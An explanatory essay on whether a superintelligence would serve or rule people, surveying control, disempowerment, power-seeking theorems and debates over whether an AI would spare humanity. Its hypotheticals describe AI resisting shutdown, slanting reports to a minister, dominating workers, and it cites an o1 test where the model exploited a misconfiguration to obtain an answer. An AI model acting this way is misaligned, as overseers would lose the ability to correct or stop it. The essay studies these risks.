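# Whether a superintelligent system would serve human ends or direct human life

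## What it means to serve or to direct

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every kind of thinking that matters. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists disagree about whether such a system would keep serving human purposes if it came to run essentials such as energy, food, money and defence, or whether people would end up living by its purposes. The disagreement is older than the computer, and it comes partly from treating several questions as one.

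Suppose a country puts a computer in charge of its power grid and food distribution. The computer matches electricity supply to demand second by second, and in a shortage it decides which districts lose power. It orders grain, routes lorries and sets how much each warehouse holds. It does this better than any ministry could. Blackouts stop, prices fall and less food rots. The law lets the minister of supply shut the computer down, using a switch in the ministry's basement. Ten years later, the engineers who ran the old control rooms have retired. The warehouses used to hold enough food for two months and now hold enough for three days, because the computer's forecasts are so good that larger stocks looked wasteful.

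Whether a superintelligent system serves a country or runs it depends on whose goals it pursues, who can overrule it, and who depends on whom.

The computer might pursue the goals the ministry wrote down, the goals citizens would endorse if they thought about it, or some approximation that came out of its training and that nobody chose. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what the people it acts for want or would endorse. Human ends, the purposes people have for themselves, differ and can conflict. Farmers want high grain prices and townspeople want low ones, so a computer that faithfully serves the ministry may help one group and harm the other. Whether the system serves any human purposes is a separate question from whose purposes count when people disagree.

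Whether people can overrule a system depends partly on laws and off switches, and partly on how the system behaves when someone tries to shut it down. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let authorised people correct, retrain or stop it, without resisting or steering them. A system is not corrigible if it leaves its off switch alone but shows a minister only the reports that make a shutdown look reckless.

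Each side's leverage over the other depends on how much the other needs what it can withhold. In the first year the computer needs line crews, spare parts and the ministry's budget, while the country could go back to its old control rooms in a weekend, which it could no longer do by the tenth year.

Whether the computer pursues human goals, whether anyone can overrule it, and whether the country can manage without it are separate questions. If the computer pursues exactly what the citizens want but has disabled the switch, having calculated that a panicking minister might one day cut off the hospitals, its goals are human goals but nobody can overrule it. If the switch works and the computer would never interfere with it, but using it would leave the cities without bread within days, the minister has full formal authority that no minister will use. The country came to depend on the computer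 this much only because it did its job well. In the first year, even a computer with goals that nobody endorsed would have posed little danger, because a technician could have unplugged it with almost no disruption to the country.

Writers on AI often call all this "the control problem". Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a narrow sense (how people can remain in control of a system once it is superintelligent) from a wide one (how to make sure that the system turns out well by human standards, which some call value alignment). The narrow sense roughly corresponds to the question of overruling and the wide sense roughly to the question of goals, but neither obviously covers dependence.

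Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, come closer to giving it one. They observe that most definitions of "loss of control" concern control of the AI system itself, when what people ultimately care about is control of things like a reliable food supply. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That takes four things:

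- the ability to set goals and to reset them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety;
- enough agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

By the tenth year, the country in the example still has the first of these, but it has the second and third only through the computer. Without it, nobody could tell where food is running short or reroute ten thousand lorries. Losing the second and third does not necessarily mean losing the first, since a parliament that has no idea how to route a lorry can still decide that no one goes hungry. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence can cause the loss. The definition is so broad that a long enough drought also takes control away, even though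 a drought does not rule anybody. Determining who directs whom therefore also requires asking where the power went.

### Three ways of losing power

Disempowerment is people's loss of effective influence over their lives or over society's course. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power over somebody, roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, from the power to do things. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But one party can gain power to do things without another losing, as when a researcher gets rich by curing cancer and the patients get well. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the power to do things, so it does not follow directly that people lose whenever machines gain. If a computer running an electricity grid learns to draw more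 electricity from the same dams, it can do more, and so can the people who use the electricity.

People might still lose out, and Bales distinguishes three forms that the loss could take.

*Domination* is subjection to illegitimate power. The computer would dominate people if it needed crews to mend lines in a winter storm and stopped food deliveries to villages whose crews refused to go. Some power over people is legitimate, such as a basketball coach's power to decide how a willing team trains, for the players' own good, or the power to enforce rationing that citizens voted for in a drought. A harder case is the computer paying the crews handsomely, but for its own purposes. On one account of legitimacy this is not domination, because the crews benefit. Bales thinks it is domination, and that the harm must then be weighed against the wage. The ability to interfere at will is enough for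 domination, even if it is never used, which is why some philosophers hold that even people who are well looked after would be unfree. Bales thinks it fairly clear that sufficiently powerful AI systems would have this ability, and devotes the paper to whether they would use it.

*Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life: to get food and shelter, form ties with others, and find some meaning in one's days. The computer could cause this without giving anyone an order. It might send most of the electricity to its own data centres, because more computing helps with whatever it is maximising, and leave the towns with four hours of power a day.

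In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its say in the decisions that shape civilisation, though everyone can still be warm and fed. The computer decides which regions get cheap power, and therefore where industry goes and which cities grow, and no election changes the result. In a harsher form, AI systems take so many resources that people have too little left to build a civilisation worth having. In a milder case that Bales describes, people keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy without consulting them. Bales concedes that some readers would not call that disempowerment.

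Which of these to expect depends largely on the scope of the system's goals. A computer that only has to balance tonight's load has no use for the entire national supply, but one whose goal spans centuries, and for which more is always better, has a reason to take nearly everything. Active domination also requires what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, in which the system is strong enough to overpower people but still has a use for their labour or faces some threat from them. Once robots repair the lines, the computer gains nothing by coercing the repair crews, though it could still take their electricity. Even inside the zone, paying people may work better than threatening them, because people under threat fight back with whatever AI systems they still control.

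Bales is describing what would follow if AI systems acquired great power and had no concern for human flourishing. Bales doubts that the radical outcomes are likely, because they require very strong assumptions and the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

Control can also pass to AI without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes human influence declining gradually as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, which weakens controls such as voting and consumer choice. The grid-and-food example is closer to this than to a takeover, because nobody could name the day the minister's switch stopped mattering.

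The ten-year story does not by itself amount to the worst case. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and of any realistic means of regaining it. They say this could happen even in a world where people survive and prosper. But delegation alone is not enough to cause it. If the ministry had kept a second control room staffed and two months of grain in store, it could have taken back the job it delegated. This kind of drift also differs from a handover, in which people deliberately transfer authority to a system they judge trustworthy. Handovers have their own advocates and critics.

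### From Butler to Minsky

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves as people select the useful ones, and concludes that people are making their own successors. He predicts that man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and will probably live better for it.

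Butler's tone is mocking, but he is making an argument. He expects the machines to be kind because they will need people to feed them, repair them and especially build more of them. He then concedes that machines may one day reproduce by themselves, since people have an interest in making that happen. If they do, they will no longer have this reason to be kind, though Butler does not draw that conclusion. He calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun, which is the minister's predicament with the switch.

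Butler recalled in a preface to *Erewhon* that the letter was the first part of the novel to be written. *Erewhon* appeared in 1872 and describes a country that has destroyed its advanced machines after reading a treatise against them. The novel adds an account of how machines could turn from servants into masters without rebelling. In the treatise, this happens by small steps, each of them convenient, until people can no longer live without the machines.

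Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and at some stage people should expect them to take control. Butler's machines prevail because people need them, whereas Turing's prevail because they think better, which is the form the worry takes today.

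Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 *Science* essay on the consequences of automation that a machine may act too fast for its users to interrupt it, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. He also doubted that a slave could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient.

Butler and Turing had already expressed the fear that robots will take over, so Müller is wrong to credit its first formulation to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. Good's contribution, in 1965, was the mechanism, a feedback loop in machine design. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people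 ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would therefore depend on the machine itself to tell them how to control it, and its advice would be worthless if it were not docile.

The remark that machines might, with luck, keep people as pets is usually attributed to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It comes from an article by the journalist Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine in November 1970. Minsky later denied making another prediction that the article attributed to him, so it is safer to treat the remark as a journalist's report than as Minsky's considered view. Butler, who compared people to horses and dogs, had offered only one reason for machines to treat them kindly, which was that people would be useful. That reason mostly doesn't apply to pets, which depend on their owner's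 inclination to keep them.

### Five outcomes

The table below sorts the outcomes people most often have in mind when they argue about this subject. These are idealized types, and the computer running the grid and food supply could move from one to another without a change in hardware. Two of them need explaining first.

An indifferent power gives no weight, for or against, to what people want. It may act just as a hostile power would while people are in its way, and differ only once they no longer are. The term "alignment" does not describe rule by the few well, because a system may be perfectly aligned with, and perfectly corrigible towards, a minister who has stopped holding elections. Bales treats this as a separate route from AI takeover. By Bales's definition, humanity as a species is not disenfranchised as long as a single dictator's whims still shape events.

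| Outcome | Whose goals does the system pursue? | Who can overrule it? | Who depends on whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient servant | Goals that people set and can change | The people it acts for, through offices they control | People rely on the system but could manage without it |
| Kind guardian | People's good, as the system judges it | Nobody | People depend on the system, which may not need them |
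| Indifferent power | Goals in which people's wishes have no weight | Nobody | People live on whatever the system leaves them |
| Hostile power | Goals that count against people | Nobody, though people may resist | People are at the system's mercy, though it may still need their labour |
| Rule by the few | The goals of those who hold the controls | Those few | Most people depend on the few, and the few depend on the system |

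## Why a system with almost any goal might seek control

A superintelligent system might seek control even if it had no wish to rule anyone. The usual explanation is that control is useful. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody can switch the system off, change the goal or cut its electricity, and a capable enough system would work this out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps that largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance. One expects whoever builds a superintelligence first to use it to dominate everybody else. The other expects the builders to lose control of it, in large part because of this argument.

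### The argument in words

The argument starts from the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* that, on this view, a machine of any intelligence could care only about paperclips, or only about turning the Earth into a tetrahedron.

The thesis is only about what is possible. It allows that a computer trained to run a power grid may be more likely to want a steady voltage than to want tetrahedra, and Gallow thinks it fair to suspect that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to want most other things. But if the thesis is true, we can't assume that a system clever enough to run a country would come to care about the people in it for that reason alone.

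An instrumental goal, such as money, is something an agent seeks because it helps achieve another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these instrumental goals "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

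Suppose the computer that runs the grid and the food supply has one goal, to keep the voltage steady. It cannot do that after the minister has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. If engineers retrain it to minimise cost, the voltage will vary more, so it has a reason to avoid retraining. Spare transformers, more power stations and more computing would all help it keep the voltage steady, so it has a reason to acquire them. A computer whose only goal was cheap bread would have much the same reasons. However, Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their own goals, and his definition of a drive allows for the possibility that engineers could remove it.

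Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he applied this to a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations it would have a reason to gather unlimited resources and remove potential threats. People might be threats, and their bodies contain matter it could use. Minsky imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turns the planet into computers to do it. Each machine takes control to protect itself and secure resources, although ruling is not its goal. What it would then do with people is a separate question.

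Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that the fear of machines seeking control projects human ambitions onto them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not come with intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. It therefore has a reason to keep operating even if it has no instincts.

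Russell's coffee example rebuts the claim about instincts, but it doesn't address LeCun's prediction about engineering. LeCun has argued that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and that engineers would correct faults as they found them.

### Counting the plans

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this dispute mathematically. The paper was presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, and most later theorems build on it. It uses a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function, R, gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward. Reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied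 by γ^t, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient agent.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To find how much power a state s gives an agent, take a distribution of reward functions, work out how well the best policy for each one does from s, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R collects starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

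To illustrate the definition, suppose a computer must choose between "off", which shuts it down permanently, and "on", which leads to a junction where it picks one of three permanent outcomes. Each of the four outcomes has a value drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. After shutdown there is nothing left to choose, so the power of that state is the average of a single draw, which is 1/2. At the junction the best policy takes the highest of three draws, so the power of that state is the average of the highest draw, which is 3/4.

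For a very patient computer, only the lasting outcomes matter. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest value, so the best plan avoids shutdown three times in four. With 99 outcomes beyond the junction, the best plan would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100. The calculation includes no term for survival. But a computer that cared only about the next step would compare shutdown with the junction itself and, if the junction's value came from the same kind of draw, would choose shutdown half the time.

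The count does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and the highest value lands on shutdown in 6 of them and elsewhere in 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this by rearranging which states get which rewards. If one set of options contains a copy of another, with the states relabelled, at least as many rearrangements favour the first set as favour the second. From a related theorem they conclude that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, without its usual scoring. Most reward functions favour staying away from a nearby ghost, because going towards it leads to only one lasting configuration, while other directions lead to thousands.

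Optimal policies are not power-seeking by definition. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one state has a power of 3/4 and its neighbour only 2/3, yet moving to the more powerful state is optimal with a probability of just one in three, because for most goals it is a detour.

### Random goals and trained goals

The result in the small case depends on each outcome's value being set independently. Suppose the three outcomes beyond the junction differ only in the colour of the control-room walls. A computer indifferent to wall colour gives all three the same value, so shutdown is compared with one value instead of three and ranks highest half the time. Counting outcomes is misleading when the modeller lists separately outcomes that the agent treats as the same.

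Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this weakness to pose a dilemma. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland held 100 lasting states in the small case, against three outcomes outside it, the best plan would go there about 97 times in 100. So if the counting argument predicts behaviour well, engineers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might instead recognise that these states are nearly alike and treat Dreamland as another way of being off. In that case, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to whether the agent would accept shutdown.

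Thorstad also objects to the rearranging. A computer that values shutdown most will shut down, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements of its values would lead it to stay on. Those 18 matter only if the computer could easily have ended up with one of them. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the road or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime. He is no more likely to commit one, though, because his values were not picked at random, and training does not pick a system's values at random either.

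This seems to me the point on which the theorems are weakest as forecasts, and Turner and colleagues saw part of it.

They note that some rearrangements may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They respond that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

Later theorems were meant to narrow the gap between random goals and trained ones. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result from perfectly optimal agents to a broad class of "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that would pursue a different goal if somebody changed a setting. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Many goals are consistent with those rewards and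 differ only over states the agent has never visited, so the counting argument applies again to those states. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint that reviews these results, describes this as replacing one idealization with another, because the proof still assumes that training produces an agent that reasons from a goal.

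How much this helps depends on how well the lessons of training carry over to new situations. Thorstad thinks they carry over well in systems that have learned from a vast range of human writing. He accepts that simple systems pick up the wrong goals. One agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he says any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already behind the best models at the time, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals might have an incentive to hide them.

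Turner and colleagues also offer a second measure of power, based on the best policy the agent actually knows. They point out that some sequence of choices would let a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that person has the power to win the lottery. In the small case, a computer that has not yet learned how to reach any particular outcome, and acts at random, averages 1/2 whether it is off or at the junction. Staying on becomes worth more to it as it learns to use its options. This suggests that the incentive grows with capability, though it leaves open what the agent's goals are.

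### From keeping options open to ruling people

A computer that avoids shutdown has not thereby taken over a country. Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the larger argument Thorstad examines, needs six claims:

- it will become feasible to build powerful AI agents;
- there will be strong incentives to build them;
- aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
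- some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people;
- this will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity;
- that would be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad argues that a theorem about shutdown mostly supports the claim about disempowerment, by explaining why people could not simply switch off a system that already sought power over them. It does much less to show that the system would seek that power. He also argues that Bostrom's formulation leaves a gap between power being useful and a takeover, because it doesn't show that agents would want power enough to sacrifice everything else they value. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying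 every competitor, perhaps because they give at least some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

Whether an agent seeks power also depends on the drawbacks of getting it. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is not trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If a machine's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would just delay the milk. Defenders often reply that a superintelligence could gain power with very few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so the reply assumes something about the machine's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to forbid. His answer is fair for drawbacks such as delay, but less convincing for the risk of failure, which should fall as capability rises, whatever the machine wants.

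Gallow grants Bostrom's premises and examines which choices a superintelligence would favour if its desires were drawn at random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. He finds no bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence as such, and concludes that the biases he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

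Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to do what its current goals require. This argument has limited bearing on the minister's case. If engineers have scheduled the retraining for tomorrow, the computer still has its old goal today, and the retraining is a loss by the standard of that goal.

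Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is the most careful defence of the idea so far, and is partly a reply to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney replaces the reward functions in Turner's model with decision trees that end in final outcomes. At any point in a tree, the agent has a set of "lotteries" available, each of which gives the probabilities of the various outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance, excludes no pattern of preferences, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney then compares two situations, A and B, in four senses of "more power".

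| A gives more power than B if ... | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | It is more likely to choose A, though not certain to |
| A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction, so that any preference gains something | It chooses A with probability 1 |
| A offers more than B once one relabels the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |
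| A extends beyond B in every direction once one relabels the outcomes | It is more likely to choose A, though not certain to |

On this approach, survival usually does count as power. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and Tarsney supposes that a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing. He admits that this assumption is an idealization. It seems to explain much of his difference from Gallow, who allows the consequences of any two acts to differ in any way. An agent may also accept some risk to reach a more powerful position, so the result is more than a rule for breaking ties.

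Real choices are seldom so easy to compare. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is content with three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should take the first path, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one of the four should take the second path, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. We can't say which path gives more power without knowing something about what the agent wants.

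The argument is strongest for the kind of system that would worry people most, one with no equals. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any alternative for every agent of the kind the theorems describe, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that if future systems have a real chance of such power, most of them will find it tempting, unless they can already expect excellent results without it or trying for it would mean giving up too much. The theorems predict little about systems that have many rivals of similar strength, as even the most powerful people do now.

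Even then, as Bales points out, a machine can gain power without people losing it. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are each so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Parties compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, and nobody has yet worked out formally when an agent that seeks power will also take it from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents around them, but they present this as an extrapolation and acknowledge that they do not understand when it would happen.

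### From a theorem to a trained system

The theorems establish a tendency among goals, under stated assumptions about how those goals are distributed and how well the agent pursues them. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual systems will be anything like random. He thinks the tendency could still matter because builders may struggle to be confident, before they deploy a system, that training has removed it. He says a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, but he does not derive that figure from his proofs, which in most cases give no probabilities.

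Turner has himself argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and the resulting system may have no goal that resembles the reward function, or no single goal at all. *The Veto Variable* therefore limits its claim to cases where proof or measurement is possible today: optimal policies, learned goals under the assumptions described above, and small simulated grid worlds. It leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. The minister cannot find out whether the computer would leave the switch alone by counting possible goals, so someone would have to examine that computer and watch what it does when a person reaches for the switch.

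## Whether abundance would lead it to spare people or ignore them

A superintelligence that controlled a country's power supply, and later perhaps a star's energy output, would have more resources than any person or state has ever had. Some people find this reassuring. Feeding and housing humanity would take almost none of those resources, so they expect the system to leave people alone or even provide for them. Others find it alarming, because a system that can supply itself with everything it needs has no reason to heed people. The two groups disagree, often without noticing, about whether the system would care what happens to people.

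### Need, care and cost

Take a scale on which 1 is the value, to the system, of using all the resources it can reach for its own goals. Let n be what it gains from having people around, for instance because they mend its power lines. Let w be the weight it gives to their survival for its own sake, and c what it gives up by sparing them. It spares them if

n + w > c

In the first year of the ministry's computer, n is large because the computer can't run without line crews, and c is large because towns and farms use most of the electricity. As the computer gains resources, robots take over the repairs, so n falls. New power stations open and the towns use a smaller share of the electricity, so c falls too. None of this changes w, because wealth makes it easier to act on a concern for people but doesn't produce that concern.

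People who expect abundance to make the system kind are thinking about how few resources it would need to spare humans, while those who expect neglect are thinking about how little it would need humans. Once both needs are close to zero, the result depends on how much the system values humans for their own sake, and that value could be negative. A system that wanted the Earth's surface undisturbed would have a reason to remove people even if sparing them took almost no resources.

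In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume thought that nobody would have any use for rules of property if nature supplied everything in profusion. He also imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were too weak to resist or to make people feel their resentment. He thought compassion would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain anybody's dealings with them. In the terms used here, the creatures would depend entirely on w.

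### The price of Earth's sunlight

Optimists often argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) attributes this claim to effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and works out what a superintelligence would give up by leaving the Earth alone.

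He imagines a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To let the Earth keep its daylight, the system must leave a hole. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres at a distance d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, so the share of sunlight that falls on it is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The hole would reduce the system's energy supply by a little under half a billionth. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who heads LVMH, is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault would never miss $77, but that isn't enough to make him send it to you. If he bought a $77 biscuit, it would be mainly because he wanted it, not because he is rich. Even if he spent $77 at a time on things at random, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, and there are far more than two billion things to buy.

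The comparison is a little unfair, because millions of people could petition Arnault, while only one species would have built a superintelligence. That difference, unlike the size of the solar system, is a reason to think that w might be above zero.

How much the system would need to care about people to spare them depends on how it values resources. With linear preferences, each extra watt is worth as much as the one before, however many the system already has. If such a system had no use for people, it would leave the hole for Earth's sunlight only if it valued their survival at more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything it could do with the Sun (w > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰). A billionth would therefore be enough, while a ten-billionth would be too little.

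Keeping people alive takes much less energy than preserving their daylight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that sustaining everyone would take 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. He concludes that the size of the solar system is irrelevant, since a system that cared about people could sustain them on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

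A system that barely cared about people might set aside a trillionth of the Sun's output for them. Leaving the hole that lets sunlight reach Earth would take 450 times as much. A trillionth would still give people about 380 terawatts, nearly twenty times what humanity uses today, and they could live on it in sealed habitats or under lamps on a dark planet. If the system always set aside a trillionth of its energy, it could leave the hole once it controlled 450 stars like the Sun. So if a system has some care for people, how much energy it has makes a great difference to how they would live.

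### Preferences that run out

Preferences are satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies them, so that more adds little or nothing. Suppose a system with a share x of the Sun's output is satisfied to the degree 1 − e^(−x/k), where k is 0.01. One per cent of the output makes it 63 per cent satisfied, and ten per cent makes it more than 99.99 per cent satisfied. If it already has all of the output, giving up the Earth's sunlight lowers its satisfaction by about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹, so almost any positive weight w on people's welfare would protect them.

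If w is exactly zero, though, nothing outweighs even that minute loss, and the system closes the hole. If its preferences have a hard ceiling, the loss is exactly zero and the system is indifferent between leaving the hole and closing it. The choice could then depend on something trivial, such as which kind of collector is easier to build.

Yudkowsky doubts that every superintelligence would be so easily satisfied. If OpenAI built a system that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1 in which the server it had to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software running the test servers, and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. Yudkowsky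 thinks that training systems on ever harder problems makes them tenacious by default.

That is evidence of persistence within a task, not of unlimited appetite. Stockfish, a chess program he also uses as an example, contests every pawn during a game but doesn't try to get more once the game is over.

He argues, more technically, that a system aiming only for a "good enough" result has no reason to avoid building a helper that maximises, since the helper's result will also be good enough. He also argues that training might leave a system with a hundred different goals, and only one has to be insatiable for the system to keep gathering resources after it has satisfied the rest. Bostrom adds in *Superintelligence* that a machine whose goal is exactly a million paperclips could never be certain it had counted correctly, and might go on using resources to check.

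The goal of certainty would be easy to outweigh. If using up the Earth raised the chance of a correct count by one part in 10²⁰, a w of one part in 10¹⁹ would be enough to save the planet. A single goal that can never be satisfied is more dangerous, because the sunlight threshold then applies again, scaled down only by how much that goal matters to the system.

### How likely a trace of care is

A trace of care could be enough for a superintelligent system to spare people, so it matters how likely such a system is to have one. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, debated this with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. Most of the exchange took place in 2023, in comments on two of Soares's posts on the forum LessWrong.

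Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, asks why a system with no concern for people would destroy them. He answers that it could use both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things, so having the larger supply gives it no reason to pass up the smaller one. Horses became much rarer after the car arrived, and those that remain are kept because some people like them. Likewise, a system that liked people would keep them alive. But Soares thinks that making a system care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment.

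Christiano replied that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the system's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more than that gain, so the outcome would depend on whether the system had one. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

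In the comments on Soares's later post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argued further that people would devote well over a millionth of their resources to the wishes of whatever weak creatures they lived alongside. Humans are the only example of highly intelligent minds, and they have this trait. He thought it would be odd to be confident that AI systems will have a million times less of it, especially since they learn from human writing and their trainers reward them for treating people well.

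Yudkowsky explains human kindness differently, according to a summary that Christiano wrote in order to attack the explanation. On this account, kindness came from about ten accidents of human evolution and history, including the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Perhaps 5 per cent of alien species would have had similar luck, and machine-learning systems almost certainly would not. Christiano replied that if ten separate things each make humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have their own lists of such things. His reply works if each cause adds some kindness on its own, but the list supports Yudkowsky if kindness needs most of the causes at once. The exchange contains no evidence that would settle which is true.

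Christiano found one argument for pessimism partly persuasive. Evolution shaped people's kindness before they were clever enough to reason their way around it, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. He accepted that a system would eventually stop being kind if its training included enough cases in which kindness was a serious handicap. How likely a system is to have a trace of care therefore depends partly on how companies train it, and not only on what minds in general are like.

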